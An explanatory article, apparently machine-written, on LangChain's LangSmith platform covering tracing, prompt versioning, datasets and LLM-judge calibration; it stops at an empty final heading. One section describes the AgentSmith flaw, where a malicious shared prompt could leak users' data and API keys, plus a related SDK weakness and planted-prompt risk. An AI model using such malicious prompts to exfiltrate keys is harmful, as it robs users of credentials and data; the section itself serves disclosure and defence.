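# LangSmith: LangChain's platform for tracing, debugging and evaluating LLM applications

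## What LangSmith is and how it grew from a debugging tool into an agent platform

LangSmith is a commercial platform for developers who build applications on large language models (LLMs). It records what an application does at each step and lets developers test changes before releasing them to customers. LangChain, a San Francisco company, opened LangSmith to a limited group of testers in July 2023 and to everyone in February 2024. Since October 2025, it has also included a service for hosting applications.

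LangChain is the name of both the company and its older product, a free open-source framework for building LLM applications. LangSmith is the company's paid product, and developers can use either product without the other.

### One refund question

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant for refund questions. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. An LLM alone cannot answer this because it has no access to the order or the shop's refund policy. So the shop's developers write code that fetches the order from a database, searches the help pages for the policy, pastes both into a template next to the customer's message, and sends the resulting text (the prompt) to the LLM. The code then sends the LLM's reply to the customer. A fixed sequence of steps like this is called a chain, which is where LangChain got its name.

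The developers could also leave the order of the steps open. They give the LLM a list of tools, such as an order lookup, the carrier's tracking data and a policy search, and the LLM chooses one. The code runs that tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the LLM again. This repeats until the LLM writes an answer instead of choosing another tool. A program that works this way is an agent. A customer's question may need one lookup or nine, and nobody can tell in advance how many.

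The LangChain framework supplies ready-made parts for both designs. Harrison Chase, now the company's chief executive, wrote the first version as a side project in the autumn of 2022. Chase (2025) recalled in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* that it was a package of perhaps 800 lines. Connectors to more models and databases followed, along with templates that got a developer started in five lines of code. ChatGPT came out a month after the first release, and the package quickly became popular. Chase and Ankush Gola started the company in February 2023.

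Suppose the assistant promises a refund to someone whose return period ended last month. The shop's server log records only the time, session number, duration and a success code, because nothing crashed. To find the cause of the mistake, a developer needs the prompt that the LLM received. Code assembled that prompt from the template, the order record and the search results, which may have included the longer return period that applies at Christmas.

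Running the question again may not help either, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently and the fault may not reappear. Agents are harder still to debug because one question sets off many calls, and an early error (the wrong order, for instance) spoils every later step that relies on it. An agent can also get stuck repeating a call. IBM's *What is LangSmith?* lists such loops, along with wrong outputs and failed tool calls, among the faults that traditional debugging handles poorly.

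### The closed beta and the public release

LangChain described the problem in much the same way when it launched the closed beta on 18 July 2023. Its main complaint in *Announcing LangSmith* (2023) was the gap between a prototype and a product. It said that anyone could build a prototype in about five lines, and that something that worked roughly 30% of the time was good enough for a demonstration on Twitter. The 30% is a figure of speech, but the point holds for the refund assistant. Whoever demonstrates it can choose the three questions in ten that work, while customers will also ask the other seven.

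LangChain then listed the problems facing the developers it spoke to, including its own staff. They could not easily see the final prompt, what the LLM returned before other code reshaped it, or the exact order of calls. They had trouble tracking cost and latency. Many had neither a good set of test examples nor a good way to score the results.

The framework itself was responsible for part of this. By Chase's account, users began to complain about LangChain that same summer, in part because it hid prompts. Its high-level functions made it quick to start with, but they also concealed what they sent to the model and were hard to customise. LangSmith therefore addressed a problem that LangChain had contributed to, though any code that fills in a long template obscures the result. Chase and Gola built LangSmith to work with any framework or none.

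The announcement named five uses:

- **Debugging.** LangSmith showed the input and output of every step, with the time it took and the tokens it consumed (tokens are the fragments of text by which model providers usually charge). A developer could open a failed call in an editor, change the prompt and run it again. LangChain added this after watching teams copy bad examples by hand into OpenAI's own test page.
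- **Testing.** Developers could collect examples they cared about and run each new version of the application over all of them.
- **Evaluating.** Simple rules, or another LLM, could score the outputs. LangChain was already enthusiastic about the second method.
- **Monitoring.** After release, the same records let a team follow cost, delay and user feedback.
- **All of this in one place.** A failure from the logs could go straight into the test set.

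The last item is the main commercial argument for LangSmith. A company can write its prompts to a file with a line or two of code, but building the screens and test tools around that file, and connecting them, takes more work. Jose Pena of Fintual, a Latin American financial start-up, said in the announcement that his company could have built what it needed in-house, but that this would have taken ten times longer and a team twice the size. Those multiples are weak evidence, because LangChain chose the quotation for its own launch and Pena was guessing at a project nobody carried out. Still, every team that considers LangSmith has to weigh it against the time and staff needed to build its own tools.

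LangSmith became generally available on 15 February 2024, when LangChain also announced a $25 million Series A investment round led by the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Gola (2024), in *Announcing the General Availability of LangSmith and Our Series A*, reported over 80,000 signups, over 5,000 monthly active teams, and more than 40 million traces in January 2024 alone. A trace is the full record of one operation, such as answering the refund question. The signup figure reflects curiosity more than use, since it includes anyone who opened an account once. The number of active teams is more informative, although Gola did not define "active".

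Sequoia Capital published slightly different numbers for the same launch, with 70,000 signups and more than 5,000 companies using LangSmith every month. The company and team counts may both be right, but they are not interchangeable because one company can have many teams. It seems wise to treat both as order-of-magnitude figures.

By this time LangSmith could show two versions' answers to the same test questions side by side. It could also attach a customer's thumbs-down to the corresponding trace and queue doubtful traces for a person to review. Gola's plans already included hosting customers' applications, so the later expansion built on an existing idea, though it went much further than Gola's one-line mention.

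### From recording agents to running them

Hosting an agent differs from hosting a website because an agent may have to stop partway through a task and resume days later. Suppose the shop wants a member of staff to approve every refund above $200, and the refund assistant reaches that point on a Friday evening. It has to keep everything it has found out and carry on from the same spot on Monday. LangGraph, a second open-source framework that LangChain released in early 2024, does this by saving the state of the work at a checkpoint. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) describes a similar refund case in which the LangChain framework connects the model to the tools, LangGraph handles the pause for approval, and LangSmith lets the retailer inspect afterwards which tools the agent called.

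LangChain sells a service that runs the servers on which such an agent waits. It first sold this service separately, as LangGraph Platform. On 20 October 2025 it renamed the service Deployment and moved it into LangSmith, announcing the change alongside a $125 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation (LangChain, 2025). Chase said the move was meant to give customers most of their tools for building reliable agents in one place. The same announcement introduced Agent Builder, which let people who don't program create an agent by describing it in ordinary words. It was then in private preview, open only to selected users.

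LangChain's later no-code product is called Fleet. In April 2026, LangChain let administrators control who may use which tools in Fleet and how much its agents may cost. A month later, it added five ready-made agents, including an executive assistant and a coding agent (Talbot, 2026, *Everything we shipped at Interrupt*). These features have little to do with debugging. Fleet is aimed at business departments, many of which will never open a trace.

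Engine, which LangChain released in public beta on 13 May 2026, stays closer to LangSmith's original purpose. It is itself an agent, and it reads the traces of other agents. Tannyhill (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Engine*, set out how it works:

1. Engine scans traces from live use for signs of trouble. These include failed tool calls, low scores from automatic checks, sudden jumps in delay or token use, negative feedback, and questions that the agent was never meant to handle.
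2. It groups similar failures into one issue with a name and a severity.
3. If the customer has connected the application's source code, Engine looks there for the cause and drafts a correction, which a developer reviews and accepts or rejects.
4. It proposes a new automatic check for that particular fault, and adds the failed cases to the test set.

Tannyhill gives the invented example of a support bot that mishandles questions about cancelling a subscription. Response times are normal, so no alarm has gone off. Engine detects the problem in 12% of the week's support sessions and finds that it began four days ago, around the time of a new release. It traces the fault to an ambiguous description of the cancellation tool, which led the bot to try to cancel subscriptions for people who had only asked about their options. The example is well chosen because a person reading traces one at a time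 would probably take each failure for an isolated mistake.

It is harder to tell how well Engine works on real traffic. In *New in LangSmith Engine*, Saltzgaber and Tannyhill (2026) reported on 25 August that Engine had scanned over 60 million traces and found more than 20,000 issues. That is about one issue per 3,000 traces, but it isn't a failure rate, because a single issue can cover thousands of traces. They did not say how many issues were false alarms or how many of the proposed corrections developers accepted. They also reported that Engine had more than doubled its score on an internal benchmark for finding issues and that its corrections scored 25% better on public benchmarks, but they left out the earlier version's scores. Engine did not yet run its corrections against a customer's test set to see whether they worked, though they named this as the next feature to build. Until then,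 developers have to test the proposed fixes themselves.

Some customers run LangSmith on their own servers to keep their data in-house, and since August they have been able to use Engine too. Engine coordinates its work on the customer's side but sends requests to a model service that LangChain operates. LangChain says this service retains no data, but a company that runs LangSmith itself so that customers' addresses never leave its servers should review this arrangement before turning Engine on.

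On 14 May 2026, a day after Engine's release, LangChain announced a private beta of LLM Gateway, which handles every call an agent makes to a model provider. A developer sets it up by changing the address to which the application sends its calls. The gateway can then remove personal data from a prompt, or refuse a call once a team, user or access key has reached its spending limit. If the refund agent gets stuck and looks up the same order all night, the gateway can cut it off at $50, whereas a trace would only show the shop in the morning what happened. According to LangChain's newsletter *August 2026* (2026), the gateway reached public beta that month and could by then also switch to a second model if the first one failed.

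The May announcements included two more services for running agents. Sandboxes, which became generally available, are isolated virtual machines where an agent can execute code it has written. Managed Deep Agents, a hosted service for agents that plan and carry out long tasks, entered public beta in August, as did the gateway.

A company that uses these newer products depends on LangChain much more heavily than the testers of 2023 did. If a gateway or host fails, the refund assistant may stop answering, whereas if a service that only keeps records fails, the shop loses some history but the assistant keeps running.

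### Money and users in November 2026

LangChain announced its latest funding round on 13 November 2026, raising $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion. CapitalG, a growth fund belonging to Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round, which brought LangChain's total funding to $460 million. LangChain intends to spend the new money on LangSmith and on hiring. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company has 435 full-time staff and wants 850 by the end of 2027.

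More than 7,000 organisations, including Nvidia, Toyota and Salesforce, use LangSmith, according to LangChain's press release, which appeared in German as *LangChain sammelt 300 Mio. US-Dollar ein* (2026). This number can't be compared with the 5,000 from early 2024 to calculate a growth rate, because the earlier figure counted monthly active teams. One organisation may contain dozens of teams, and LangChain did not say how much an organisation has to use LangSmith to be counted.

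Traffic is better evidence that use has grown. In October 2025 LangChain reported twelve times as many traces per month as a year before, though it did not give the underlying number. According to the press release, one customer, Clay, now monitors hundreds of millions of agent executions a month with LangSmith. The whole platform logged about 40 million traces in January 2024. An execution may not be quite the same unit as a trace, but the gap is wide enough that use has almost certainly grown. The release also says that Workday, a maker of business software, cut the time for deploying a new agent from five months to less than a day. LangChain did not explain what the five months had consisted of, so it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to LangSmith.

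LangSmith's revenue is not public. Deutscher's *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (2026) explains that LangChain's frameworks are free and that the company charges for LangSmith, so LangSmith's sales would be the natural test of the company's $3 billion valuation. Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) notes that LangChain has disclosed neither its revenue nor the share of customers who stay. The investors presumably saw both figures, but outsiders have only the price they paid and LangChain's own counts of who uses the product.

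## Finding a fault in a trace and correcting the prompt

When the refund assistant wrongly promises a refund, the developer starts with the trace of that request. A trace consists of runs, each of which records one unit of work, such as a call to the LLM, an order lookup or a search of the help pages. The runs are nested as the program executed them, with the run for the whole request at the top and the calls it made beneath it.

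When a customer writes several times in one conversation, each message gets its own trace, which includes everything the agent does in response. LangSmith links these traces into a thread if the application sends the same `thread_id` with each. The developer can also read the thread as a trajectory, which LangChain defines as a flat, ordered list of messages. It shows what the customer wrote, what the model answered and what the tools returned, with each message appearing once. The trajectory is much shorter than the nested runs, which repeat the conversation because an agent usually sends all of it to the LLM again at every call.

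Each run stores its inputs and outputs, start and end times, status, any error message and the identifier of the run above it. According to LangChain, the record of an LLM call also includes the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, and the cost of each. The inputs normally contain the full list of messages that the model received, which the shop's server log lacked.

Developers can label runs with tags and metadata, which help to filter and group them later. A tag is a plain string such as `refund`, and metadata pairs a name with a value, such as `release: 4.2`. Feedback is a score attached to a particular run, so a customer's thumbs-down might become a 0 under `helpful`. The application needs the run's ID to attach the score, and a developer can set that ID in advance instead of using the random one LangSmith assigns.

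A trace can hold at most 25,000 runs, and LangSmith rejects any further runs. A refund question produces only a handful, but an agent stuck in a loop all night could reach the limit, and the trace would then be missing the end of the episode.

### Getting an application to send its runs

LangSmith stores only the steps that an application reports to it. The reporting code is called instrumentation, and developers can add it in several ways.

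An integration takes the least work. LangSmith has integrations for LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries, among others, and they capture inputs, outputs and metadata automatically. Each integration covers only what passes through its library. If the shop uses the OpenAI integration, LangSmith receives the LLM calls, but the order lookup is the shop's own function and won't appear in the trace until someone instruments it.

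For functions like that, LangChain recommends a decorator, which is a line above a function that adds behaviour without changing the code inside:

```python
@traceable(run_type="tool")
def look_up_order(order_number):
    ...
```

Every call to `look_up_order` now produces a run, which LangSmith places under the traced function that called it. The `run_type` label affects how LangSmith displays the run. With `retriever`, for example, it shows each document the search returned.

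When a decorator doesn't fit, perhaps because only ten lines of a long function matter, Python developers can wrap those lines in a `trace` block and set its inputs and outputs themselves.

Developers who want full control can build the tree of runs by hand with an interface called RunTree. LangChain advises against this in most cases because the links between runs are easy to get wrong. The setting that turns off the decorator and the `trace` block also has no effect on RunTree, so a team that turns tracing off to keep customer data on its servers would still send whatever its RunTree code posts.

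The remaining route is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording and sending traces, in which a run is called a span. It suits a company that already uses a general monitoring tool, such as Datadog, Grafana or Jaeger. The application reports each span once, and a separate program called a collector sends copies to LangSmith and the monitoring tool.

Spans can disappear on this route without warning. LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry* explains that LangSmith confirms receipt of a batch before processing it. If a span names a parent that never arrives, LangSmith holds the span for a while (12 hours by default on a customer's own servers) and then drops it. If the shop's website starts the trace and reports only to Datadog, while the refund agent reports to LangSmith, the agent's spans have a missing parent. The developer then finds nothing in LangSmith, even though every transmission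 appeared to succeed. Marking the topmost span that LangSmith receives as the root fixes this.

Short scripts have a similar problem because they may finish before LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), the library that contains the decorator, has sent the last runs. The SDK sends runs in the background so that customers don't have to wait for it. A short script should therefore call the `flush` method before it exits.

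### A wrong answer after 12.4 seconds

In this invented trace, a customer asks for a refund on a cracked kettle and gives the order number as #10482. The kettle arrived 65 days ago, and the shop allows 30 days for returns. The agent promises a full refund after 12.4 seconds.

| Run | Time | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 1.4 s | The customer's message and a list of tools | A request to look up order "#10482" |
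| Order lookup | 0.3 s | "#10482" | Nothing |
| Model call | 2.1 s | The conversation so far, with the empty result | A request to search the policy for "refund damaged item" |
| Policy search | 7.9 s | "refund damaged item" | The 30-day rule |
| Model call | 0.7 s | The conversation so far, with the 30-day rule | A promise of a full refund |

LangChain suggests scanning the trajectory for anything odd, then opening the run that produced it in the Details view, which shows inputs, outputs, timing and errors. The false promise of a refund is in the final model call. Its input contains the 30-day rule but no delivery date, so the model could not have determined whether the customer was still within the 30 days.

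The error started in the order lookup, which returned nothing, so the date was missing. A likely cause is the "#" in the lookup's input, "#10482". If the shop's database stores order numbers without the "#", the search will find no match. The developer can check this in a minute by running the lookup with and without it. Filtering for failed runs would probably have missed this run, because a lookup that finds no order has not crashed and may well have the status "success".

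Most of the delay came from the policy search, which took 7.9 of the 12.4 seconds, or 64%. The three model calls took 4.2 seconds in total, so switching to an LLM twice as fast would save about two seconds. Cutting the search to half a second would bring the total down to 5.0 seconds, but it would not improve the answer, because the search had already found the right rule.

These durations add up to the total only because the steps ran one after another. Agents often call several tools at once, and then the developer has to compare start and end times instead of adding durations.

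The developer can also check whether other customers ran into the same fault by highlighting a value in the Details view, such as the release number in the metadata, and turning it into a filter for the whole table of runs. If the empty lookups begin with release 4.2, the next step is to examine that release's changes. The developer can add the failed run to a test set from the same screen.

### What the trace leaves out

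The policy search appears as a single 7.9-second block. Inside it, the shop's code might rephrase the query, call a search service and sort the results. Unless someone instrumented those functions separately, the trace can't show which of them was slow. A missing step sometimes leaves a visible gap, where the parent run lasts longer than the runs beneath it explain, but a quick step doesn't. If an uninstrumented function had cut the delivery date out of the order record, the developer would see a complete record leave the lookup and a shorter one reach the model, with no run recorded in between to explain the difference.

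The trace records the text that went into the model and the text that came out, but more instrumentation won't explain why the model promised a refund without knowing the date. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and LangSmith displays this as a "thought block" next to the reply. This reasoning can be a useful clue, especially if it contains a sentence like "the order is probably recent", but it is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer. It is more reliable to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

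### Changing the prompt in the Playground

The Playground is LangSmith's editor for testing changes to an LLM call. According to LangChain, a developer can open a single call there, change the prompt, model or tools, and rerun it without running the rest of the agent.

For the refund case, the developer opens the final model call. The prompt appears as a list of messages, each with a role, and one of the roles is for tool output. LangChain's *Create a prompt* suggests using these tool messages to test how a model behaves after receiving particular data. The developer can therefore type in the order record that the lookup should have returned, with its delivery date 65 days ago, and run the prompt ten times, since the answer can vary. If the model now refuses the refund every time, the missing record was very probably the cause.

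The developer then restores the empty result and adds an instruction that if the lookup finds no order, the agent should ask the customer to check the number and not say whether a refund is due. This again takes several attempts. The new instruction makes the agent safer when a lookup fails, but the lookup still fails for everyone who types a "#", and the search is as slow as before. Fixing those two problems requires changes to the shop's code.

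The Playground runs only the one call, so a test there can miss faults that appear when the whole agent runs. For instance, the new instruction might lead the agent to repeat the lookup five times before it asks the customer anything. In *How should I version and manage prompts?*, Husain makes this objection to vendors' prompt tools in general, including LangSmith's. Husain considers them convenient for quick changes but says they can't fully execute an application's own code. Husain recommends notebooks, documents in which developers can run code piece by piece, because the prompt works with the real tools there.

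A prompt may also load in the Playground incomplete. *Prompt name is not selected automatically when i go from trace to playground*, a post on LangChain's user forum, reports that the saved model settings did not carry over. LangChain replied that it was working on a better solution. Another post, *Prompt Playground does not support the Responses API*, describes a prompt from an agent built with OpenAI's tools that loaded without its instructions. LangChain may have fixed both problems since, but comparing the messages in the Playground with those in the trace takes little time and helps avoid testing the wrong prompt.

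### Releasing a new version

The developer usually saves the prompt as a template, with gaps for the details that vary from one customer to the next. The refund template might contain `{customer_message}` and `{order_record}`, which the application fills in for each request. According to LangChain's *Prompt engineering concepts*, every save creates a commit, a fixed version with its own identifier (a hash), and the developer can view the changes from the previous commit or go back to an earlier one.

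A commit can also carry a tag, here meaning a movable label for one version of the prompt. LangSmith reserves two of them, `staging` for a version in final testing and `production` for the one that customers get. To release the corrected refund prompt, someone opens it in LangSmith and promotes the new commit to Production. The shop's code contains a line like this:

```python
prompt = client.pull_prompt("refund-answer:production")
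```

When the label moves, the application picks up the new version the next time it fetches the prompt, with no edit to that line. Anyone with the right permission can move the label back if the correction makes things worse.

This is quick and lets people who don't program make changes. LangChain points out that the best person to write a prompt may be a product manager or a subject expert. If the head of customer service notices false refund promises on a Saturday, they can have a corrected prompt live within minutes.

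Changing a prompt in LangSmith bypasses code review, even though a one-word edit can alter which customers get refunds. At most software companies, a programmer who changed the refund rules in code would need a colleague's approval. An edit can also make the template inconsistent with the code. If someone renames `{order_record}` to `{order}`, the application will keep supplying the value under the old name. LangChain's *Manage prompts* describes a partial safeguard, a mode in which only named owners may promote a version or move its labels. By default, anyone in the workspace with permission to tag prompts can do either, and a promotion takes effect as soon as they confirm it.

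Fetching prompts at run time also makes the application depend on LangSmith's servers. The SDK reduces this risk by keeping recent prompts in memory. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically*, the SDK supplies the stored copy at once and checks for a newer one in the background. A change therefore doesn't reach every server running the application at the same moment, and after an emergency rollback some customers may still get an answer from the faulty prompt.

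The alternative is to pin the prompt by writing a commit's hash in the code in place of `production`. A new version then requires a change to the code, which goes through the usual review and tests. This takes longer, and even a weekend correction needs a programmer. Some teams prefer not to fetch prompts from LangSmith at run time. LangChain's *How to sync prompts with GitHub* explains how to copy each new version to GitHub, so that it is stored with the application's code. Husain would go further and treat prompts as part of the software from the start, storing them in Git (the version-control system behind GitHub) and releasing them with the code.

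Pinning seems the better choice for an assistant that promises refunds, since an unreviewed sentence can cost the shop money before anyone notices. Mistakes matter less in a tool that summarises meetings for staff, so there the speed is probably worth more. Teams that fetch the production version at run time can still add checks. LangChain's *Best practices* recommends automatic tests on each new commit and a manual decision before the commit reaches production. Either way, a team should be able to find out later which version gave a particular answer. LangChain's *Open a prompt from a trace* shows that a run's metadata includes the hash of the prompt it fetched, and developers can filter traces by that hash.

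### Prompts written by strangers

LangSmith also has a public library, the Prompt Hub, where users share prompts for others to try or copy. LangChain does not review these prompts. A saved prompt can include model settings as well as text, and some of those settings affect where an application sends its data, so using a stranger's prompt carries a risk similar to installing a stranger's software.

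The security company Noma Security demonstrated the danger with a flaw it named AgentSmith. A malicious prompt in the hub could expose whatever a user typed or uploaded, along with the user's OpenAI key, the secret code that lets software use and charge an OpenAI account. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The Hacker News reported that Noma Security told LangChain about it on 29 October 2024 and that LangChain released a fix on 6 November.

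The public learned of the flaw only in June 2025. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* states that neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited it, and that private prompts and the rest of the platform were unaffected. However, victims would have seen no sign of the theft, so they would have had little reason to report anything. Alger's (2025) *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* quotes Thomas Richards of the software security company Black Duck, who expects public libraries of this kind to remain a target until their operators vet what people upload.

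GCVE's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026) dates the first advisory on a related weakness in the SDK, CVE-2026-45134, to 13 May 2026. The SDK treated public prompts from strangers the same way as prompts from the user's own organisation, although either could change how an application behaved. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) gives the weakness a severity of 7.1. Since version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript, the SDK has blocked public prompts unless the developer explicitly allows them with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". OSV advises developers to use that option only after reading the prompt, however trustworthy its publisher seems.

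The SDK requires no such consent when an application fetches a prompt from its own organisation. Someone who steals a LangSmith key with permission to edit prompts could save a harmful version there, and an application would load it if it always fetches the newest version rather than a pinned earlier commit.

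## Testing a change with datasets, model judges and pairwise comparison

The corrected refund prompt handled the cracked kettle case, but the shop also answers questions about late parcels, unwanted gifts and missing parts. An instruction that fixes one answer can make another worse, so before releasing the new version, the developer runs it and the old one on the same questions and compares the results.

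### Building a dataset

LangSmith stores the test questions in a dataset. Each entry, called an example, holds an input and, optionally, a reference output (the expected answer). The application receives only the input. The reference output goes to the evaluators, which can be functions, LLMs or people, and which score the application's output.

LangChain suggests writing the first 10 to 20 examples by hand, covering both common and awkward cases. A handwritten set includes only problems that someone at the shop thought of, so it would probably miss a customer typing "#". Developers can help fill this gap by adding examples from traces that received a thumbs-down, took unusually long or ended in an error. They have to write the reference output for these themselves, because the recorded answer was wrong. A dataset full of past failures is harder than ordinary traffic, so a version that passes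 70% of it may do much better with customers.

An LLM can generate more examples from existing ones, which works best when the originals are good. It can write angry, terse and misspelt versions of the kettle question, but it is less likely to come up with a new kind of problem.

For the refund assistant, the developer should also freeze the order records used in the tests. An order delivered 20 days ago is within the 30-day limit today but won't be in two weeks, so a correct reference output would become wrong.

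### Choosing an evaluator

Code is the best evaluator for anything a fixed rule can check, such as whether the agent looked up the order before answering. Code checks are cheap to run and return the same result every time, but they are poor at recognising meaning. For example, a rule that searches for the word "refund" will miss "you'll have your money back by Friday".

An LLM judge can catch that sentence. The developer writes the criteria into a prompt, chooses which parts of the run and the example to include, and sets the form of the verdict. LangChain's *How to define an LLM-as-a-judge evaluator* lists three forms: true or false, a category, or a number within a range. True or false is usually the safest choice because few people could explain the difference between a 6 and a 7 for politeness, and LLMs are also inconsistent at fine distinctions, as LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge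 with Human Corrections* acknowledges.

Decision models, such as Jev, are a newer option for verdicts that fit a fixed form. The developer asks for the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a level on an ordered scale, rather than writing a judge prompt. A decision model suits a question like "Does this reply promise a refund?", but an LLM judge is probably better for a question that needs a page of explanation about the shop's exceptions. Developers can set up decision models on LangSmith's website, but LangChain does not yet support them in its SDK.

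People should review the cases where a mistake would have serious consequences or the criteria are still unclear. LangSmith's annotation queues show reviewers one run at a time beside a list of criteria, and can require several reviewers per run. Reviewers can also write assertions, statements that a good answer must satisfy, such as "asks the customer to check the order number". An LLM judge can then grade later versions against each assertion, so reviewers don't have to write an ideal reply.

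LangSmith can merge several scores into one weighted average, such as LangChain's example of 70% accuracy, 20% clarity and 10% conciseness. With those weights, a clear and concise reply that falsely promises a refund still scores 30%, so the shop would do better to keep accuracy as a separate score.

### Finding what the new version broke

Running one version over the dataset produces an experiment, which contains the outputs, the scores and a trace for every example. If the old prompt passes 15 of 20 examples and the new one passes 17, the new prompt may have fixed four examples and broken two that used to work. LangSmith's comparison view marks regressions in red and improvements in green, so the developer can find the two broken examples and read their traces. If the new prompt's output in one of them wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the higher total doesn't justify releasing the prompt.

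Running each version several times also makes sense, since an apparent regression may be due to chance. LangSmith keeps earlier versions of a dataset, so the developer can make sure that both experiments used the same examples.

### Scoring live traffic

All of this is offline evaluation, which takes place before release. Online evaluation scores real conversations after release, usually only a sample to limit the cost. It can't compare answers with reference outputs because nobody has written any for questions that have just arrived.

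The evaluator does receive the input, the output and the steps in between, so it can check whether they fit together. It could flag any reply that promises a refund when the trace contains no delivery date, which would have caught the kettle case. But if the help page is out of date, a reply that follows it will still pass. Once a person has answered a flagged question correctly, the developer can add the question and answer to the dataset, and the next version has to pass that test offline.

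### The argument over LLM judges

When it launched LangSmith in 2023, LangChain called itself "extremely bullish" on LLM judges in the long term. It acknowledged that critics considered the method "conceptually shaky and practically costly", but pointed to encouraging results from leading laboratories and expected costs to fall. The conceptual objection is that if an LLM can't be trusted to answer the customer, it seems odd to trust another one, or even the same one, to mark the answer.

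*Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) gives two replies: a judge may have information that the application lacked, such as the reference output, and checking an answer is easier than producing one. The first reply is strong for offline tests, where the judge mostly compares two texts, but much weaker for live traffic, where there is no reference output. The case for using a judge on live traffic therefore depends mainly on the second.

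Chase conceded that developers also had to write and debug the judge's prompt. To address this, LangSmith lets people correct the judge's verdicts, then stores the corrections and adds them to its prompt as examples for later evaluations. This suits criteria that people recognise more easily than they can describe, but it doesn't measure whether the judge has improved.

A year later teams were still telling LangChain that their scores did not match what a colleague would have said. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) presented a tool for measuring the mismatch. For the refund assistant, it works like this:

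1. The developer picks a criterion, such as correctness, and sends a selection of past outputs to an annotation queue.
2. Someone who knows the refund policy marks each output 1 for good or 0 for bad and adds it to a reference set. LangChain's *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* recommends at least 20 of these, with a balance of 0s and 1s.
3. The developer writes a prompt for the judge and runs it over the labelled outputs.
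4. LangSmith shows the two sets of marks side by side, with an alignment score. The developer reads the disagreements, adds instructions that address them, and runs the judge again. The score of the last saved prompt stays on screen for comparison.

The alignment score is the percentage of outputs on which the judge and the person gave the same mark. This raw agreement can be badly misleading when most answers are good. Suppose the reviewer marks 50 answers and finds 45 good and 5 bad. A judge that approves everything agrees with the reviewer on 45 of the 50, or 90%, and catches no failure at all. A stricter judge might catch 4 of the 5 bad answers while wrongly rejecting 5 good ones:

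| | Approves everything | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers approved | 45 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Bad answers caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Alignment score | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

A developer who chose by alignment score would pick the useless judge, the one that approves everything. Cohen's kappa, in the last row, corrects for the agreement two markers would reach by chance, given how often each says "good". Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For the judge that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

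LangChain's advice to balance the labels largely avoids this problem, because the same judge would score only 50% on 25 good and 25 bad answers. A team that labels a random sample of its traffic won't have that balance. Kappa can also mislead when a set has few failures, because one or two disagreements can change it a lot. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge had low kappa on two measures despite high overall agreement, because nearly all the labels were the same. The simplest safeguard is to count the two kinds of error separately, as in the first two rows of the table.

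An alignment score based on 20 labels is also imprecise. A judge that matches 18 of 20 has a score of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The score tends to be too high as well, because the developer keeps rewriting the prompt to fit those same 20 answers. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to revise the judge on one set of labelled answers and test it on a separate set. Developers can do this in LangSmith by dividing a dataset into named subsets called splits.

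The choice of reviewer also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. If the shop's head of customer service and its accountant disagree about goodwill refunds, they need to settle that before aligning a judge with either view.

### Judges that LangChain trained itself

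In August 2026 LangChain launched Tuned Evaluators, judges that it trains and maintains so that customers don't have to write a prompt. The first, Perceived Error, reads a whole thread and returns true if the user seems to think the agent made a mistake, for example because they corrected it, repeated a request or rejected an action. *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error* (Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy, 2026) reported that Perceived Error beat every frontier model on LangChain's own benchmark and cut the cost of evaluation by 82%. The announcement did not give the scores, so customers can't tell from it how many errors the evaluator misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

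Perceived Error is useful for finding frustrated customers who never press thumbs-down. It would probably have missed the false refund promise in the kettle example, because the customer had no reason to complain until the money failed to arrive. If the thread ended with that promise, it would not have qualified for evaluation, because LangChain requires at least two traces in a thread. A shop that worries about false promises still needs its own judge to detect them.

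### How reliable the judges are

LangChain's guide to calibrating judges cites a well-known result that strong LLM judges agree with people about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. People agree with one another about as often. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how informative that figure is by running 21 models as judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments.

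On MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people had called a tie, all 21 models agreed with the human labels 79% to 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, which has 350 harder items with objectively correct answers, the same models ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o got 67% (kappa 0.31) and Claude Opus 4.6 got 96% (kappa 0.88). So 80% agreement on MT-Bench doesn't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that have it, so current judges may well do better. The spread between models is still a good reason to test a judge on the shop's own refund cases.

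The study also measured order bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its position. It gave each judge every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the same question would not have corrected the bias.

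### Comparing two answers directly

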